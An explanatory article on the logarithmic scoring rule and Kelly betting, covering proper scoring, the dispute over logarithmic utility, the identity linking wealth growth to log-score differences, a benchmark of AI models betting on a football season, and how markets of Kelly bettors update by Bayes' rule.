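# The log score and Kelly betting: forecast accuracy as wealth growth

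## The log score, betting prices and Kelly's rule

The logarithmic scoring rule, or log score, grades a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Kelly betting is a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. John L. Kelly Jr., a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956. The score comes from statistics and the rule from communication theory, but the two are closely connected, because a forecaster who bets by Kelly's rule grows their wealth at a rate equal to their own log score minus the market's. Later researchers used this connection to explain how prices in a prediction market adjust to events, and to describe sensible probabilities for unproved mathematical statements.

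### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of p, the log score is log p if it rains and log(1 − p) if it stays dry. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of 80% scores −0.32 if it rains and −2.32 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores −1 either way. The maximum is 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right. Reversing the sign gives log loss, which is minimised instead of maximised.

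The log score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe. Many rules that seem reasonable are not proper. *Scores FAQ*, a help page from the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they gave to the outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on 6, the honest forecast of 1/6 averages 0.72 points under this rule, while a forecast of 5% averages 0.80. The rule therefore rewards forecasters for exaggerating how unlikely a 6 is. Under the log score, the honest forecast averages −0.65, compared with −0.78 for a forecast of 5% and −0.72 for a forecast of 30%.

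The general proof takes a line of calculus. A forecaster who believes the probability is π and reports p expects a score of

π log p + (1 − π) log(1 − p).

The slope of the expected log score in p is proportional to π/p − (1 − π)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below π, zero at p = π and negative above it. The honest report, p = π, is therefore the only one that maximizes the expected score.

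A forecaster's log scores for a run of events add up to the log score for the whole run. This is because the probability they give to the run is the product of the probabilities they gave to each event in turn, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Anyone who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and because scores add, no later success can repair the total. Near-certain forecasts are also penalized heavily when they are wrong. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the score by 0.013 if the event happens and lowers it by 3.32 if it does not.

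The statistician I. J. Good gave an early statement of the log score in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. In *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), he offered it as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and mentioned a connection with information theory. All of Metaculus's scores now derive from it. The platform's Baseline score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log score), so a forecast of 50% earns 0, and a forecast of 80% earns +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Its Peer score averages the differences between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the scores finite. Other organisations prefer the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute did so before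 it introduced a rescaled version in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The Brier score is also proper, but its worst value on a yes-or-no question is 1, so a forecaster who is certain and wrong receives a finite penalty.

### Prices, odds and the noisy tip

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A contract's price q expresses odds, because a dollar spent at that price returns 1/q dollars, stake included, if the event happens. At a price of 0.25, a successful $1 bet returns $4, which a bookmaker would quote as 3 to 1, and a price of 0.50 is an even-money bet. Someone who gives the event probability p expects to make p − q dollars on each contract, so a contract is worth buying when p exceeds q. Deciding how many to buy is harder, because it takes more than comparing p with q.

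Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games between evenly matched teams over a private wire before anyone else hears them, and who can still bet at even money. If the wire never errs, the gambler should stake everything and double their wealth each time. If the wire is noisy and each tip is right with probability p, say 60%, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, (2p)^N times the starting sum after N bets. After ten bets, expected wealth is 6.2 times the starting sum, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of holding nothing and a 0.6% chance of holding 1,024 times the starting sum. The probability of ruin tends to 1 as the number of bets grows.

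So let the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of current wealth instead. W wins and L losses multiply wealth by (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L, in whatever order they come. Take the logarithm and divide by the number of bets. By the law of large numbers the share of wins settles at p, and the average settles at

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is the growth rate. It is highest at f = 2p − 1, which for a 60% tip means staking 20%. The growth rate is then 0.029, or about 2% compound growth per bet, as Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, works out. Here is how other fractions do with the same tip, for a gambler who starts with 1:

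| Fraction staked | Growth rate per bet | Median wealth after 300 bets | Mean wealth after 300 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | 91 | 380 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 0.029 | 420 | 129,000 |
| 40% | −0.004 | 0.48 | 10.6 billion |
| 100% | −∞ | 0 | 5.7 × 10²³ |

If the gambler bets more than a critical fraction of their fortune each time, here about 39%, the fortune shrinks towards zero even though every bet is favourable. People do not find this obvious. Lynn recounts an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave $25 each to 61 people with financial or quantitative training and let them bet on a 60% coin for half an hour, with winnings capped at $250. Only 21% reached the cap, and 28% went bust.

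Kelly wrote that the logarithm appears because "it is the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets", so the law of large numbers applies to it, and not because of how much the gambler values money. He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. That gambler's gains add instead of multiplying, so he should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. In the comments on *Kelly isn't just about logarithmic utility*, John Wentworth pointed out that many high-frequency traders are in a similar position, because their opportunities have limited capacity and they could not bet twice as much with twice the money.

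The same reasoning gives the stake at any price. A bettor who spends a fraction f of their wealth on contracts at price q has f/q contracts for each unit of wealth. Their wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and by 1 − f if it does not. Writing b for (1 − q)/q, the profit per dollar on a win, the expected logarithm is

p log(1 + bf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

Setting the slope to zero gives pb(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + bf), hence f = p − (1 − p)/b, and putting back the price gives

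f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

At q = 0.50 and p = 0.60, the formula gives 20%, the same stake as for the noisy tip. Lynn's second example is a loaded die that lands on 6 with probability 0.2, at a price of 1/6. The expected profit per dollar is again 20 cents, but the formula gives a stake of only 4% because the bet on the die loses much more often. If p is below q, the formula gives a negative number, and the bettor should instead spend a fraction (q − p)/q of their wealth on the opposite contract, at price 1 − q.

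Kelly had shown only, as he acknowledged, that this gambler ends up ahead of others who also bet fixed fractions. A cleverer gambler might stake more after losses, or stop when ahead. Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), allowed strategies that depend on everything that has happened so far. He proved that the ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's converges, with probability 1, to a finite limit. That limit is zero if the rival's shortfalls in expected log growth add up to infinity and the rival never risks total ruin. Breiman also showed, under a mild technical condition, that Kelly's rule has the shortest expected time to reach a distant enough target. These results concern limits. For a fixed number of coin tosses and a fixed target, a different strategy is most likely to reach the target, and it does not depend on how favourable the coin is. The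 Kelly bettor's chance of success approaches that strategy's only as the number of tosses grows. Breiman assumed independent bets of the same kind; Algoet and Cover, in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (1988), removed that assumption.

### The dispute over logarithmic utility

These theorems don't settle whether anyone should bet this way, and the economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that most people should not. Economists describe a person's taste for risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to each level of wealth so that the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Kelly's rule is right for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes letters in which Samuelson compared this investor, Dick, with Tom, whose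 utility is the square root of wealth, and Harriet, whose utility is −1/wealth. Offered the 60% tip at even money, Tom maximizes his expected utility by staking 38% of his wealth, Dick by staking 20% and Harriet by staking 10%.

A long run of bets does not move Tom or Harriet towards Dick's answer. When bets are independent, the expected square root of a product is the product of the expected square roots, so the stake that is best for Tom on one bet is also best on each of a thousand. The same is true for Harriet. Samuelson, in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011), concluded that for any utility of this power form, Kelly's rule is suboptimal at every horizon and never a good approximation.

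Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, reached much the same view, though Demski started out finding the rule attractive and looking for its justification. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) was Demski's response to *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post in which the pseudonymous SimonM argued that Kelly is about repeated bets. Demski replied that someone who simply wants the most expected money should stake everything on each favourable bet, however many there are. If that behaviour looks mad, Demski argued, the mistake is to assume that money is worth the same to a millionaire as to a pauper.

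A better defence is that Kelly's rule does best in the typical case, where the share of wins is close to its probability. Demski's counterexample is a game of 100 fair coin flips that pays back three times the stake on heads and nothing on tails. A player who starts with $100 and stakes half their money each time doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so they finish with $100 if there are 50 heads, $400 if there are 51 and $25 if there are 49. The last two results average $212.50, so small departures from the typical ratio do not cancel, and someone who cares about average wealth cannot ignore them. Demski makes a related objection to the physicist Ole Peters's derivation of Kelly's rule, which averages growth over time instead of wealth over possible outcomes. Demski argues that choosing to measure growth as a ratio already introduces the logarithm.

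Demski had also hoped that many rounds of betting would make any cautious person act as if their utility were logarithmic, but dropped the idea after learning that Jan Mossin had proved it fails for power utilities. Demski still thinks Kelly betting is a decent rule of thumb, because human utility seems to be roughly logarithmic in money. Bounded utility does not generally justify Kelly's rule either. Samuelson noted that if utility has a ceiling and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed fraction is optimal, and the best plan usually takes more risk than Kelly's when the bettor is poor and less when the bettor is rich.

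Defenders answer that the Kelly bettor almost surely ends up ahead. Samuelson (1979) granted this in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, writing that the log maximiser will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". More precisely, against any rival who keeps to an essentially different fixed strategy, there is with probability 1 a time after which the Kelly bettor is richer for ever, but nobody knows in advance when that time will be. After 300 bets with the 60% tip, a Kelly bettor has about an 81% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes half as much, and it takes roughly 1,050 bets to reach a 95% chance. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes the general point that the wait can be very long when the bets are risky.

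Being ahead in the end also doesn't limit a Kelly bettor's losses along the way. Ziemba, who defends Kelly betting and has practised it, reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, where each bet had an expected profit of 14%. Starting with 1,000, the median Kelly bettor finished with 17,269, but 130 runs made no gain and one ended with 18. Half Kelly, which stakes half as much, had a median of 8,043, with 46 runs making no gain and the worst ending with 145.

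SimonM also argued that no other strategy can beat Kelly more than half the time, and Demski accepted this as an argument that does not rely on logarithmic utility. The claim is false for short games. A bettor who stakes 21% on a single 60% tip finishes ahead of Kelly's 20% whenever the tip is right, which is 60% of the time. Breiman's proof does show that, over any number of bets, the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's never exceeds 1. A rival therefore has at most one chance in ten of holding ten times as much at any chosen date. This guarantee needs no assumption about utility, but it concerns relative wealth. Tom can accept it and still stake 38%, because he wants a small chance of an enormous fortune and does not mind that Dick will probably be richer.

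Harry Markowitz, whom Ziemba quotes, identified what divides the two camps. If a person's utility function for final wealth stays the same as the game gets longer, the utility they get from Kelly's rule need not approach the best available, but if they value the growth rate they achieve, the rule is optimal in the limit.

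## Why wealth growth equals a difference in log scores

In a market with no fees, a Kelly bettor can buy contracts on every possible outcome, at prices that add up to 1. Each contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs. The bettor divides all their wealth among the contracts, spending a fraction p on an outcome to which they give probability p. At price q, this buys p/q contracts for each dollar they own, so if that outcome occurs, their wealth is multiplied by p/q.

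The logarithm of p/q is log p − log q. The first term is the bettor's log score, and the second is the log score the market would get if its prices were forecasts. Over a run of bets the factors multiply and their logarithms add, which gives

log(final wealth ÷ starting wealth) = bettor's total log score − market's total log score.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, states the same result for a gambler and a bookmaker. It holds exactly on every sequence of outcomes, even if the events are dependent or everybody's probabilities are wrong. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, give an example with a shuffled deck of 26 red and 26 black cards. A gambler bets at even money on the colour of each card in turn, using a count of the cards already dealt. The probabilities based on this count make each of the roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ possible colour orders equally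 likely, so the gambler's total log score is always −48.8, while the market's is −52. The gambler is therefore certain to finish with 9.08 times their starting money.

Spending everything is equivalent to following the formula for a single contract, even though that formula usually leaves the bettor holding cash. Buying equal numbers of every contract returns the money whatever happens, so it is as good as cash. With a forecast of 60% and a price of 0.50, a bettor can put 60 cents of each dollar on "yes" and 40 cents on "no", or put 20 cents on "yes" and keep 80. Either way they end up with $1.20 if the outcome is "yes" and $0.80 if it is "no". When a gambler spreads their whole wealth, the odds affect only what the bets pay. Kelly remarked that such a gambler "ignores the posted odds in placing his bets".

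If the outcomes have true probabilities π, the expected growth rate is the sum of π log(p/q) over all of them. Adding and subtracting the sum of π log π splits this into

growth rate = D(π||q) − D(π||p).

Here D(π||p) is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the expected log-score shortfall of someone who forecasts p when the true distribution is π, and it is zero if p equals π and positive otherwise. Cover and Thomas read the formula as the market's distance from the truth minus the bettor's. A good forecaster therefore makes no money against an equally good market. In a World Cup forecasting tournament in MacKay's mathematics department, the head of department copied the bookmakers' probabilities and was in second place with a few games to go. Betting at those probabilities, without fees, would have earned nothing.

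A Kelly bettor's growth rate is their expected log score minus the market's. Log scores are never positive, so the bettor's score alone could not describe a Kelly bettor who makes money. With m outcomes at m-for-1 odds, each outcome is priced at 1/m, so the market's log score is always −log m and the growth rate is log m plus the bettor's expected log score. For a yes-or-no question at even money, that is 1 plus the log score, using base-2 logs. Metaculus's Baseline score is this quantity times 100, so a score of +68 corresponds to turning $1 into $1.60.

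### A worked example

Suppose an event happens 70% of the time and the market always prices it at 0.50. Three forecasters, who always say 70%, 60% and 90%, each start with 1 unit of money and bet by Kelly's rule. The event happens in 70 of the next 100 trials.

| Forecast | Share of wealth staked | Average log score | Growth rate (bits per bet) | Wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | −0.881 | 0.119 | 3,700 |
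| 60% | 20% | −0.912 | 0.088 | 430 |
| 90% | 80% | −1.103 | −0.103 | 0.0008 |

The market's average log score is −1, and subtracting it from each forecaster's score gives the growth rates. The forecaster who says 90% is right that the contract is too cheap and wins 70 bets out of 100, but still loses nearly all their money. Each win multiplies their money by 1.8, and each loss leaves them with a fifth of it. They would need at least 74 wins to make a profit, which has about a 22% chance of happening.

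The price of 0.50 and the forecast of 90% are both 20 percentage points from the truth, so the Brier score would rate them equally on average. The log score rates the forecast worse because it penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1. The relative entropy is 0.119 for the market and 0.222 for the overconfident forecaster, and the difference is the rate at which the forecaster loses money. Any forecast between 50% and about 86% would make money here.

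Relative entropy also measures the danger of offering bets at one's own probabilities. Someone who knew π and bet against a forecaster at fee-free prices of p would grow their wealth at the rate D(π||p). Judd (2018), in *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models*, therefore suggests that forecasters who doubt their models should publish odds that add up to more than 1. The excess would be just large enough to protect them from a better-informed client, and users could judge from its size how much the forecasters doubt their models.

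### Tips and data compression

Kelly's main result concerned the value of information. Suppose a bettor who knows the true probabilities receives a tip before each bet. Without the tip, their wealth changes by a factor of π/q. With it, the factor is π′/q, where π′ is the probability of the outcome given the tip. The price q cancels, so the tip adds log(π′/π) to their log wealth. On average, this gain equals the mutual information between the tip and the outcome, which is also the average improvement in the bettor's log score. The 60% tips on Kelly's noisy wire provide 0.029 bits each, which is the gambler's whole growth rate, and infallible tips provide 1 bit.

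Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already shown that suitably coded messages can pass through a noisy channel at this rate with as few errors as one likes. Kelly's gambling example gave the rate a meaning that doesn't depend on coding.

Cover and Thomas show that, at m-for-1 odds, the best achievable growth rate and the entropy of the outcomes add up to log m. Entropy is both the log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and the smallest average number of bits per outcome needed to record the results. Each bit of predictability therefore doubles the gambler's money and saves one bit of storage.

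They also describe how to turn a gambler into a compression program. The gambler bets at even money on each digit of a string of n zeros and ones, and ends with S times their starting wealth. The message goes to an identical twin, who would place the same bets. The sender lists all possible strings in order and gives each one a share of the interval from 0 to 1, equal to the probability that the gambler's bets assign to it. The sender transmits enough binary digits to mark the share belonging to the actual string. The twin repeats the calculation, adds up the shares until they reach the transmitted number, and reads off the string. The message takes about n − log S bits, so each doubling of the gambler's wealth saves one bit. The 70% forecaster's bets would compress the 100 results above to 89 bits. With the 90% forecaster's bets, the message would take 111 bits, more than the 100 needed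 to write the results down directly.

The same idea can be used to measure how predictable English is. In an experiment that Cover and Thomas report, 12 people bet on the next letter of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, at 27-for-1 odds on the 26 letters and the space. Over 75 letters, their bets gave an estimate of 1.34 bits per letter, compared with log 27, or 4.75 bits, for letters chosen at random. The difference of 3.41 bits is the growth rate of wealth, which increases more than tenfold with every letter. Shannon had obtained 1.3 bits in 1950 by asking people to guess letters rather than bet on them.

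### What breaks the identity

Racetracks and bookmakers take a cut by setting prices that add up to more than 1. If the prices total 1.053, a bettor who spreads all their wealth across the outcomes loses log 1.053, or about 0.075 bits, on every bet. That is nearly two-thirds of what the best forecaster earned in the example. Buying every contract no longer returns the full stake, so the bettor should keep some wealth in cash.

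Kelly worked out how much a gambler should keep in cash and how much to bet on each outcome. The gambler first ranks the outcomes by p/q, the expected return per dollar. Starting from the top, the gambler adds each outcome to the list of bets if its p/q exceeds (1 − P)/(1 − Q), where P and Q are the total probability and total price of the outcomes already listed. When no more qualify, (1 − P)/(1 − Q) is the fraction of wealth b to keep in cash, and p − bq is the fraction to bet on each listed outcome. If no p/q exceeds 1, the gambler makes no bet.

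This procedure can recommend a bet that loses money on average. Suppose the probabilities of three outcomes are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prices are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.33. The gambler should stake about 46% of their wealth on the first outcome and 19% on the second. Each dollar staked on the second outcome loses about 6 cents on average, but the bet is still worth making because it pays in one of the two cases where the first bet loses.

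When the track takes a cut, a gambler's wealth no longer reflects everything in their forecast. If an outcome they didn't bet on occurs, they are left with the fraction b of their wealth, however they had divided the remaining probability. On a yes-or-no question where each side costs 0.525, anyone whose forecast lies between 47.5% and 52.5% makes no bet, so their wealth stays the same even though their log score still changes with every result.

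Missing contracts have a similar effect. Suppose the only bets available on a football match are that the home side will win or that it will not. Two forecasters start with the same amount of money. One gives a home win, a draw and an away win probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the other gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the match is drawn, their log scores are −1.74 and −3.32, but they still have the same amount of money because they made the same bets. With a separate contract on each result, the first would have ended up three times as rich as the second. Erkip and Cover (1998) give the corresponding result for tips in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*. A tip adds exactly its mutual information to the growth rate when there is a bet on every outcome, as in a horse race, but in a general stock market the mutual information is only an upper limit.

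Stake limits can remove most of the reward for accuracy. If a bookmaker limited the three forecasters in the example to $1 a bet, and all were rich enough to want to stake more, each would bet $1 on the event every time. All three would finish $40 ahead, including the one whom Kelly betting nearly ruined.

Finally, the identity assumes that a bet does not change the price, but a large bet can. Suppose two equally rich people pool their money and divide the pool in proportion to what each staked on the outcome that occurs. One believes an event has a 70% chance, and the other has staked half their money on each side. The first person maximises expected log wealth by betting as though the probability were about 64%, because each extra dollar they stake on the event worsens the odds they get. *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* studies a group of forecasters who bet among themselves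 in this way. The resulting score is not proper, but under realistic conditions near-honest forecasts are an equilibrium, so no forecaster gains by being the only one to deviate.

### Bankrolls as a measure of accuracy

If two Kelly bettors start with equal wealth and face identical prices with no fees, the market's score cancels out of the comparison, so whoever ends up richer must have the higher total log score. Researchers have still found cases where money and scores rank forecasters differently, each time because of how the researchers set up the betting.

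In *Economic Darwinism*, Johnstone (2007) simulated a market in which anonymous gamblers queue to bet against a bookmaker, who sets prices by Bayesian reasoning. Johnstone fixed the correct ranking of several analysts in advance, then checked which measures recovered it. The log and Brier scores were more likely to recover that ranking than a count of wrong calls or a "Kelly score", the profit from Kelly bets on an analyst's forecasts. Even a gambler interested only in future profits did better by following the analyst with the best probability score than the one who had made the most money.

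The bookmaker's margin helps to explain this, since forecasters earn nothing when their probabilities fall between the buying and selling prices. Suppose an event has a true probability of 53%, and a bet on either side costs 0.55. Forecasters who say 53% and 47% both stay out of the market, so their wealth never differs. Over 1,000 such events, their log scores would differ by about 10 bits on average, which without the margin would make the 53% forecaster roughly a thousand times richer than the other.

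Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, reaches the opposite conclusion for forecasts that change over time, such as a team's chance of winning as a game goes on. Beuoy has the models bet against each other after every update, at a price that balances their bets, while keeping the positions they already hold. In one example, Bob gives the home team 80%, 50%, 50% and 80% at the start of the four quarters, and Alice gives it 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the home team wins, their average log loss is the same, 0.66, but Bob has lost $9.45 of his initial $50 to Alice. He bought at 65 cents before the price fell to 50, and then bet against the team before the price rose to 80. By the last quarter the two agree and their bets have closed out, so the final result doesn't change either one's wealth.

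Average log loss scores every forecast against the final result, whereas bankroll growth scores each forecast against the next price and only the last one against the result. If each model made only one forecast, the two methods would have to agree.

Beuoy tested both methods on simulated games in which the first side to 100 points wins, provided it leads by two. One model knew each side's true chance of winning a point, and the other had a fault. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 games in which each method favoured the correct model.

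| Fault in the wrong model | Kelly bankroll | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Says 53% per point when the truth is 50% | 55.1% | 49.9% |
| Says 50% per point when the truth is 53% | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| Overreacts to the last ten points | 96.0% | 73.1% |
| Drifts at random | 74.4% | 57.6% |

The first two log-loss figures are close to how often the first side wins, which is half the time if it has a 50% chance of winning each point and about 80% of the time if it has a 53% chance. Average log loss therefore mostly reflected who won, since a single result decides the score of every forecast in a game. Bankrolls were especially useful for identifying models whose forecasts moved for no good reason, because those models kept buying high and selling low.

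Carrying each model's money over to the next game increased the bankroll's advantage. Across 110 pairings of right and wrong point probabilities, the bankroll was the most accurate measure in 50 after one game, while log loss or the Brier score was better in 46. After five games, the counts were 98 and 11. Still, a single event can change a bankroll substantially. Beuoy ran a contest between two basketball models over 84 games and more than 31,000 plays of the 2023 NBA playoffs. One last-second basket by the Boston Celtics raised one model's share of the money from 47% to 69%, because that model had given the Celtics a 19% chance and its rival had given them only 5%.

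*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five leading AI models of the time a simulated £100,000 each and had them bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season. The models received past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds, and wrote their own prediction programs. They had to place at least one bet, however small, on each of 120 matchdays. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%. Each model played the season five times, and its reward was the change in the logarithm of its money.

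| Model | Average return | Excess log loss over the market | Average number of bets | Lost everything in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | −7.9% | 0.016 | 115 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −11.2% | 0.016 | 202 | No |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | −51.6% | 0.054 | 221 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | −66.0% | 0.068 | 360 | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | −89.6% | 0.080 | 178 | Yes |

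All five models lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. Those with worse forecasts lost more, as the identity would suggest, but the size of the losses does not follow from it. A full Kelly bettor with an average shortfall of 0.016 over 115 bets would lose more than 70% of their money, even without a bookmaker's margin. GPT-5.4 lost only 8%, presumably because it staked much less. In one run it concluded that it could not beat the market and cut its bets to pennies.

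Other agents staked far too much. A Kelly bettor who never gives anything a probability of 0 cannot lose everything, yet six runs ended in bankruptcy. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when betting. One Kimi K2.5 agent had a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount, but accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. The log-loss figures also cover only the matches the agents bet on, where their forecasts differed most from the odds and so probably contained their worst errors.

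A person with two years' experience of football modelling had a week to prepare and made 5.1% on the same season. They tried about 260 predictive variables, kept fewer than 10 and placed only 39 bets. Those bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall, according to their own model's probabilities.

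## How a market of Kelly bettors updates by Bayes' rule

When everyone in a market bets by Kelly's rule, their beliefs and wealth together determine the price. Each result moves money towards the bettors who thought it more likely, which changes the price of the next contract. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) showed in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that these price changes follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence.

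In the model, an auctioneer matches buyers with sellers and keeps nothing. The bettors' wealth adds up to 1, so a bettor's wealth w is also their share of all the money. A Kelly bettor with belief p can spend wp on "yes" contracts and the rest on "no" contracts. If the event happens, the "yes" contracts pay out all the money in the market, so the auctioneer must sell exactly one unit of them. The price of that unit is the bettors' total spending on it, the sum of wp, which is their average belief weighted by wealth.

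This average can be far from what the public believes. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders in political markets differ widely from voters on every characteristic observed. The average also gives more weight to richer traders.

A bettor's share of the money changes from w to wp/q if the event happens, and to w(1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. An observer might think that exactly one bettor has the right probability, and give each bettor a chance w of being that one. The observer's probability for the event is then the sum of wp over all bettors, which is the price q. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each w by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't, so the new chances equal the bettors' new shares of the money.

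Suppose two bettors hold 50 each, and one gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. The price of a "yes" contract is 0.6. The first bettor spends 25 on "yes" contracts and the second spends 16.67 on "no" contracts, so each gets 41.67 contracts.

| | First bettor (0.8) | Second bettor (0.4) | Price of the next contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 50 | 50 | 0.600 |
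| If it happens | 66.67 | 33.33 | 0.667 |
| If it does not | 25 | 75 | 0.500 |

The price has moved because the more accurate bettor now has more money, even though neither bettor has changed their mind. If the event happened a second time, the first bettor would hold 80 and the price would rise to 0.72.

### How far the price can fall behind the best bettor

Bayes' rule gives good forecasts if one of the bettors is right. Beygelzimer and colleagues also proved a guarantee that does not need this assumption. Let L be the market's total log loss over a run of events, and Lᵢ the total for a bettor who starts with a share w. Since log wealth grows by the difference in log scores, this bettor finishes with w × 2^(L − Lᵢ). Nobody can own more than all the money, so this number is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

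L ≤ Lᵢ + log(1/w).

If 100 bettors start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most 6.64 bits. This excess, called log regret, has the same limit for a hundred events or a million, even if an adversary chooses the results.

Over a whole run, the market's log loss can equal the best bettor's but can't be lower. The total amount of money never changes, so at least one bettor must finish no poorer than they began, and that bettor's log loss is no higher than the market's.

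Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors who started with equal wealth and bet on 150 events, each with a 50% chance of happening. Each bettor had a fixed belief about that chance, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The price stayed very close to the share of events that had happened so far. After 15 events, 10 of which had happened, the richest bettors were those who believed the chance was about two-thirds. The spread of wealth across beliefs almost exactly fitted a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, which is what a Bayesian who began with every probability equally likely would reach after the same 15 events. The price was close to the mean of that distribution, 11/17, or about 0.65.

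### Fractional Kelly and unstable prices

Many gamblers stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, because full Kelly betting is too volatile or because they don't fully trust their own probabilities. A little algebra shows that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a different belief:

λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

At a price of 0.6, a half-Kelly bettor who puts the probability at 80% makes the same bet as a full-Kelly bettor who puts it at 70%. The fraction λ can therefore express how much a bettor trusts their own belief relative to the price. If the belief rests on 20 observations and the bettor thinks the price reflects 80, λ should be 20/(20 + 80), or 0.2. Giving weight to other people's forecasts is often wise. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the simple average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

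However, this caution makes prices less stable. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with λ = 0.2 for everyone, the price was still swinging after 150 rounds, long after the share of successes had settled near 50%. The price behaved like an average of past results in which each result loses 4% of its remaining weight each round, so a result 17 rounds old counts half as much as a new one. Bettors with bad beliefs lose money slowly when they stake little, so wealth stays spread across bettors and recent results can still shift it.

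With fractional Kelly, traders with wrong beliefs may even survive forever. In *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bottazzi and Giachini (2016) analysed a market with two such traders. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, the traders believe 0.3 and 0.8, and both use λ = 0.4. If the first trader owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.3, and the second bets as if the probability were 0.5, its true value, and gains on the first. If the second owns nearly everything, the price is about 0.8, and the first bets as if the probability were 0.6 and gains on the second. Neither can drive the other out, so the price keeps moving between their beliefs. Bottazzi and Giachini proved that the average price generally does not settle at the true probability, contrary to what earlier simulations had suggested, and that in some cases one trader's belief is closer to the truth than the average price is.

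### One person as a collection of bettors

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant applies the equivalence in reverse, treating a single Bayesian as a group of Kelly bettors. In his example, he has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads. His friend also has $100 but thinks tails has a 90% chance. A third person, Marge, has $200 and thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a 65% chance. At even odds, Garrabrant bets $20 on heads and his friend bets $80 on tails. Marge bets $60 on tails, which equals the net of the other two bets.

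The coin lands heads, leaving Garrabrant with $120, the friend with $20 and Marge with $140. Marge now thinks Garrabrant is six times as likely as the friend to be right, which raises her probability of heads to about 53%. On the next toss she bets $8 on heads. Garrabrant bets $24 on heads and the friend bets $16 on tails, so their net bet is again the same as hers. The bets would not match if everyone put all their money on the outcome they thought more likely. On the first toss, Marge would have bet $200 on tails, while the other two bets would have cancelled out.

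Garrabrant uses this picture to argue for Kelly betting without assuming logarithmic utility or repeated bets. Before the toss, he has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. He suggests that they own his money in proportion to their probabilities, so the heads self owns $60 and the tails self owns $40. Putting all $100 on heads would take $40 from the tails self. If each self bets its own money on the outcome it will see, the two bets partly cancel and leave $20 on heads, which is the Kelly bet.

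If a win pays only 95 cents per dollar staked, betting on both sides wastes money, so Garrabrant has the two selves bargain using John Nash's rule, which here maximises (wealth if heads)^0.6 × (wealth if tails)^0.4. The logarithm of this product is expected log wealth, so maximising it again gives the Kelly stake, now about $17.90.

The argument replaces a claim about the value of money with a claim about fairness between possible selves. People who want to maximise expected money can reply that a 40% chance of seeing tails doesn't entitle anyone to $40. Demski's objection to Peters's derivation also applies here, because choosing to maximise a product already introduces the logarithm.

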